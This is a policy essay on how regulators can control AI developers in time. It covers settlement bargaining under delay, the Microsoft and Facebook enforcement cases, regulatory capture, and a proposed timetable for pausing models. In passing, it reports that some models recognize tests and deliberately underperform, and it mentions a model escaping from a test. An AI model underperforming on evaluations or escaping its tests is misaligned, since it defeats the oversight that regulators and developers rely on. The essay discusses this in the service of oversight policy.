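To control an AI developer in time, a regulator must act before a model does serious harm and before the developer replaces that model with a newer one. Once the harm is done, the regulator can only punish, and if the model has already been replaced, it may end up bargaining over a product that the developer no longer cares about.

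The second deadline is short. Anthropic gave a few organizations a preview of Claude Mythos in early April 2026 and launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, according to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!*. By early August it had also launched Opus 5, which the same site's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Fable 5.2 followed in November. A regulator that opened a case about Fable 5 on its release day would have had two months before a cheaper model outperformed it on many tasks, and five months before its direct successor arrived.

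Regulators can ease this deadline by regulating the company instead of the model. The policy researcher Dean Ball argues for this approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because developers now adjust their models almost weekly. A company's promise about how it tests its models still binds it when it releases the next one. Evidence about one version is harder to use against the next, because the company can reply that the new version fixed the problem.

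### What delay does to the bargain

In the original bargaining example, a firm with a 60 percent chance of being fined $10 million at trial would pay up to $8 million to avoid the trial, and the regulator would accept as little as $5 million. That calculation did not account for time. Suppose the firm also earns $1 million a month from the disputed product, the case would take six months to try, and the product will be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

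- If sales continue until the verdict, a deal that halts them now costs the firm 6 × 1 = $6 million in profit. The most it will pay falls to 8 − 6 = **$2 million**. The regulator wants $5 million, so there is no deal.
- If the regulator stops sales first, a deal that lets them resume is worth $6 million to the firm. The most it will pay rises to 8 + 6 = **$14 million**.

The law, the evidence and the fine are the same in both cases, so the $12 million gap comes entirely from who loses money during the delay. A firm that is still selling gains from each month its lawyers can delay a settlement, while a firm that can't sell wants to settle quickly. How fast the two sides settle therefore depends largely on whether the regulator can stop sales first.

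A regulator without that power can still get an early halt by accepting less money. Suppose it thinks each month of sales does the public $1.5 million of harm. Halting now prevents six months of harm, or $9 million, which is more than the $5 million the regulator could expect from a trial. It should therefore be willing to drop the fine, and any payment between zero and $2 million suits both sides.

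This trade has a limit, because a regulator can't pay a firm to stop. If the product earned $2 million a month, halting would cost the firm $12 million and fighting only $8 million, so it would refuse even a deal with no fine. Large AI developers could easily be in that position. A company with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion under the EU's AI Act, which is an expected fine of €0.9 billion at the same odds. Over a six-month case, the company would do better to keep selling any model that earned much more than €150 million a month, less than 4 percent of its turnover.

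The $14 million figure is also a problem because it exceeds the maximum fine. As in the Anthropic example, even a firm that was certain to win would pay to get its product back, in this case up to $8 million (2 + 6). If a judge could lift an unjustified halt within a month, that firm would pay at most $3 million, while a firm with a weak defense would stay under pressure. Fast review therefore removes much of a regulator's leverage over innocent firms but much less of its leverage over guilty ones.

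### Microsoft and Facebook

Two well-documented cases show how long it can take to enforce a negotiated promise against a technology company.

| | Microsoft and the European Commission | Facebook and the US Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Promise becomes binding | December 2009 | August 2012 |
| Breach begins | May 2011 | About December 2012, according to the FTC |
| Conduct stops | July 2012 | June 2018 at the earliest |
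| Penalty | €561 million, March 2013 | $5 billion, July 2019 |
| From breach to penalty | 22 months | 6 years and 7 months |

In December 2007 the Norwegian browser company Opera complained that Microsoft was using Windows to favor its own browser, Internet Explorer. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009) lists the dates that followed. The Commission sent Microsoft its formal objections 13 months later, and Microsoft first offered commitments in October 2009. Within ten weeks, the Commission had collected outsiders' comments, obtained changes and made the commitments binding. The offer came 22 months into a 24-month process, and the bargaining was quick once Microsoft wanted a deal.

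Microsoft promised to show European Windows users a screen on which they could choose a browser. People had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010. Microsoft then left the screen out of an update to Windows 7, and 15 million users never saw it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission had relied on the company to report on its own compliance, and the report was wrong. The Commission fined Microsoft an amount equal to about 19 days of its profit at the 2009 level. Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner, concluded that commitments must be "crystal clear and self-executing" and said the Commission would monitor firms more strictly, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Regulator will be 'stricter' in monitoring commitments made to resolve competition concerns*.

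Facebook's 2012 consent order required a privacy program and an independent audit every two years. When the FTC approved the order, it noted that one commissioner had voted against it, partly because Facebook still denied liability. The agency later alleged that within four months Facebook had removed a notice telling users that their friends' apps could collect their data, and that it went on sharing such data until at least June 2018. The FTC (2019) called the resulting penalty the largest ever for violating consumers' privacy. It was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the share of turnover that the AI Act allows.

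In both cases, most of the delay came before the regulator acted. Microsoft's breach ran for 14 months before the Commission documented it, and the Commission took another eight months to impose the fine. Facebook's breach ran for more than five years, while the FTC's investigation took about one. Both companies had stopped the conduct months before they paid. Quicker detection would have helped much more than quicker penalties, as with BP at Texas City.

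The FTC tried to fix this in its second order. The auditor must do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers say. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance every quarter and faces personal penalties if he certifies falsely. But the audits still happen only every two years. At the pace from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, a developer could release four new versions between audits.

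These are also two of the worst cases. By March 2013 the Commission had accepted 29 sets of antitrust commitments under its 2003 powers, and Microsoft was the first company it fined for breaking its commitments. Most firms may have complied, or the Commission may have missed other breaches, as it missed Microsoft's for 14 months.

### What is harder about AI

A halt on sales gives a regulator leverage only over products that are for sale. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and tools they never intend to sell are largely outside any formal regime (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers to tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). But this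 year's break-ins happened during tests, so harm can occur before there is a product to withdraw.

A negotiated promise can go further than the law, as when Alliance Laundry agreed to hire safety staff that no OSHA rule required. An AI developer might likewise accept limits on its internal models in return for permission to keep selling a public one. But the regulator would then be using a dispute about one model to control another, and demands unrelated to the alleged breach look like a politically motivated shakedown. The regulator would need to explain publicly how its demands relate to the alleged breach.

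The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a project that Microsoft helped to fund, Reed, Austria and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact works badly when AI acts on its own, because nobody can reliably reproduce what the system did, its explanation may be false, and one breach reveals little about the next. They add that a firm may prefer not to know what its system did, because careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator would use against it. In the bargaining example, if missing logs cut the regulator's chance of winning from 60 to 30 percent, the firm saves $3 million by not keeping them. Treating missing records as a separate breach would remove that incentive if the penalty were at least as large as the saving.

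Regulators can test the model directly, but some models recognize a test and deliberately underperform, according to research that Mehta cites. Outside testers also tend to get less access than the developer's own staff. Mehta suggests giving their hours less weight when access is limited, so that 1,000 hours of testing through the public interface would count as 200. The numbers are placeholders, but discounting the hours would stop a developer from presenting a lot of shallow testing as proof of safety.

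Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no order can get the copies back. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. A halt on further distribution then prevents little harm, so the regulator has no reason to accept less money for it, and the case is only about the fine. Any useful deal has to come before publication. (Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change.)

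A regulator's power to stop sales also ends at the border. If only a fifth of the firm's profit in the example came from the regulator's territory, a halt there would raise the maximum the firm would pay from $8 million to $9.2 million, rather than to $14 million. The US government was able to take Anthropic's models offline everywhere because the company is American. European officials could not have done the same, and a developer with no staff or assets in Europe might not pay a fine.

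Fines are small next to what developers spend. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue that has spent $10 billion on AI over three years, roughly the threshold for a large developer in the FRONTIER Act, would face a maximum EU fine of $150 million, or about 16 days of its AI spending. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation would equal about eight hours of that spending. A developer that believed it was weeks ahead of a competitor might reasonably treat either fine as a cost of staying ahead.

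### Capture in AI policy

A regulator in a hurry has less time to check what a firm tells it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from new technology may expose it to regulatory capture instead. It argues that the danger is greatest where innovation is rapid, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

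The best-known study of regulatory capture in AI is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, about how the industry influences American policy. The interviewees were policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees were worried about rules that were too weak, not about the classic form of capture, in which big firms use strict rules to shut out small ones. Most also did not think the industry had already captured American policy.

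The study is small and measures opinion. It covers enforcement much less than the content of the rules, because in early 2024 there was hardly any enforcement to discuss. The interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. This matters for any later attempt to prove capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test starts with a clear statement of what the public interest required, and the experts don't agree on one for AI.

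Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They found little support in the comments for the theory that firms capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence overall, and those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is reassuring about public comments, but the study doesn't show which comments the agencies followed or cover what firms say in private.

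The EU has chosen to start with private talks. In the AI Office's compliance dialogues, a developer's engineers explain their own safety work to officials, with no rival expert present to disagree. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic than Tran and colleagues. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe the industry's control of regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. The two conclusions may differ partly because Tran and colleagues looked only at the most open part of the process.

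Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Developers want to hire the same people who can evaluate frontier models. An SEC lawyer who wants a private-sector job can show toughness in court, but an official who spends two years in confidential dialogues has no public record and so has less reason to be tough. A strict ban on later industry jobs can deter recruits. Tighter rules might barely shrink a federal workforce of millions, but a team of 38 could be in trouble if three good people turned down offers.

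Governments also want their own firms to win. The US Commerce Department promotes American business and would oversee AI security under the FRONTIER Act, so it could face the same conflict between promotion and oversight that Britain's Department of Energy had over North Sea oil. Mehta notes that the mission of Commerce's testing center was rewritten in 2025 to emphasize standards and innovation. Europe has fewer developers to protect, but it has faced American threats over its fines.

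### Use the powers early, or prove the case first?

Shortly before the AI Office's powers took effect in August, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders, asking them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk and helped organize the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and to act before an incident, since a biological risk might give no warning.

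The Commission calls its technical compliance talks the "first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers where those talks fall short. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that other European bodies, including the data protection board, have pressed for strong enforcement. After four months, the Commission has not gone beyond formal questions.

Some evidence supports Touzet's view, since ASIC's lawsuit against Equity Trustees may have helped bring about Macquarie's settlement a month later. An agency that never uses its strongest powers also risks becoming what Ayres and Braithwaite call a "benign big gun".

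The argument for going to court first is that the law is unsettled, including on whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. If the Commission acted early and lost, firms would offer less to settle every later case. A power to stop firms before a court rules also leads innocent firms to pay, and a government may use it without publishing its reasons, as one did in June.

A regulator that always had to win in court before it could stop a model would nearly always be too late. Even without a trial, the revised Bank of America settlement took five months, as long as the gap between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

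The two positions are easier to reconcile if fines and halts follow different rules. A fine can wait for a court because it still punishes the developer even if it comes two years late. The evidence required for a halt should depend on how long the halt lasts. In a hypothetical case, stopping a model costs its developer and customers $250 million a week, and the attack officials fear would do $20 billion of damage.

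- A two-week halt costs $500 million. It is worthwhile if it has more than a **2.5 percent** chance of preventing the attack.
- A six-month halt costs $6.5 billion, and needs a chance of more than **32.5 percent**.

Officials can therefore justify a short halt, but not a long one, with thin evidence. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, and an official who wants to stop a model will be tempted to choose a number that justifies stopping it. A halt that expires automatically is a better protection than the formula.

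### A fast procedure with safeguards

A regime built on these lines might run to the following timetable. The exact deadlines matter less than their order.

| When | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Before any dispute | Each developer agrees to triggers, such as a test result that requires tighter controls | The regulator publishes the triggers and applies them to every developer |
| Day 1 | The regulator pauses a model, or only its riskiest function | Written reasons, with a public summary |
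| Day 3 | The developer sees the evidence | It can propose a narrower pause |
| Day 14 | The pause ends unless a judge extends it | The regulator needs stronger evidence for each extension |
| By day 60 | The developer makes binding promises, or the regulator brings formal charges | Affected outsiders get two weeks to comment |
| Later | The regulator seeks any fine | Full court review |

The timetable is tight but plausible. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a deal and a technical fix in 18 days, and the European Commission spent ten weeks on Microsoft's promises, including a month for comments. The EU could impose the pause through interim measures, but only if a breach of the law is likely and there is also a danger.

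Agreeing on triggers in advance would save the most time, because the two sides would bargain before either knew which model was at stake. Mehta proposes something like this, modeled on banking rules that require more capital as risk builds up. Safeguards would tighten automatically as a developer's models became more capable, and working groups would have response plans ready. Nobody has tried it, and Mehta presents it as a voluntary pilot because no US agency has the power to require the reports it would need. AI regulators also have very little data for setting thresholds, whereas banks have decades of loss data.

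The promises should bind the company and cover its later models, including those it uses only internally. They should set a daily penalty for each broken promise, so that the total doesn't depend on how the regulator counts violations, as it did in OSHA's case against BP. Testers whom the regulator chooses should have the same access as the developer's own staff and report every few weeks. Checking that often would be expensive, but a breach that goes unnoticed for 14 months would last through two or three generations of models.

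To guard against capture, the officials who hold the friendly dialogues should not decide whether to impose a pause. ASIC separated its enforcement staff from its supervisors in this way, although a team as small as the AI Office's might struggle to do the same. The regulator should also publish its file on each case it closes or drops. The usual objection is commercial secrecy, but a model's secrets lose value quickly once its successor is released, so delaying publication by a year might be enough. Details of how to break a safeguard could stay confidential for longer if later models have the same weakness.

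Compensation is the hardest part to settle. If a judge finds that a pause had no basis, it seems fair for the government to repay the developer's losses, and the prospect of paying would make officials careful. But at $10 million a day, a wrongful two-week pause would cost $140 million, and an agency that feared such a bill might never pause anything. A cap would reduce that fear but leave the developer bearing most of the cost of the regulator's mistake.
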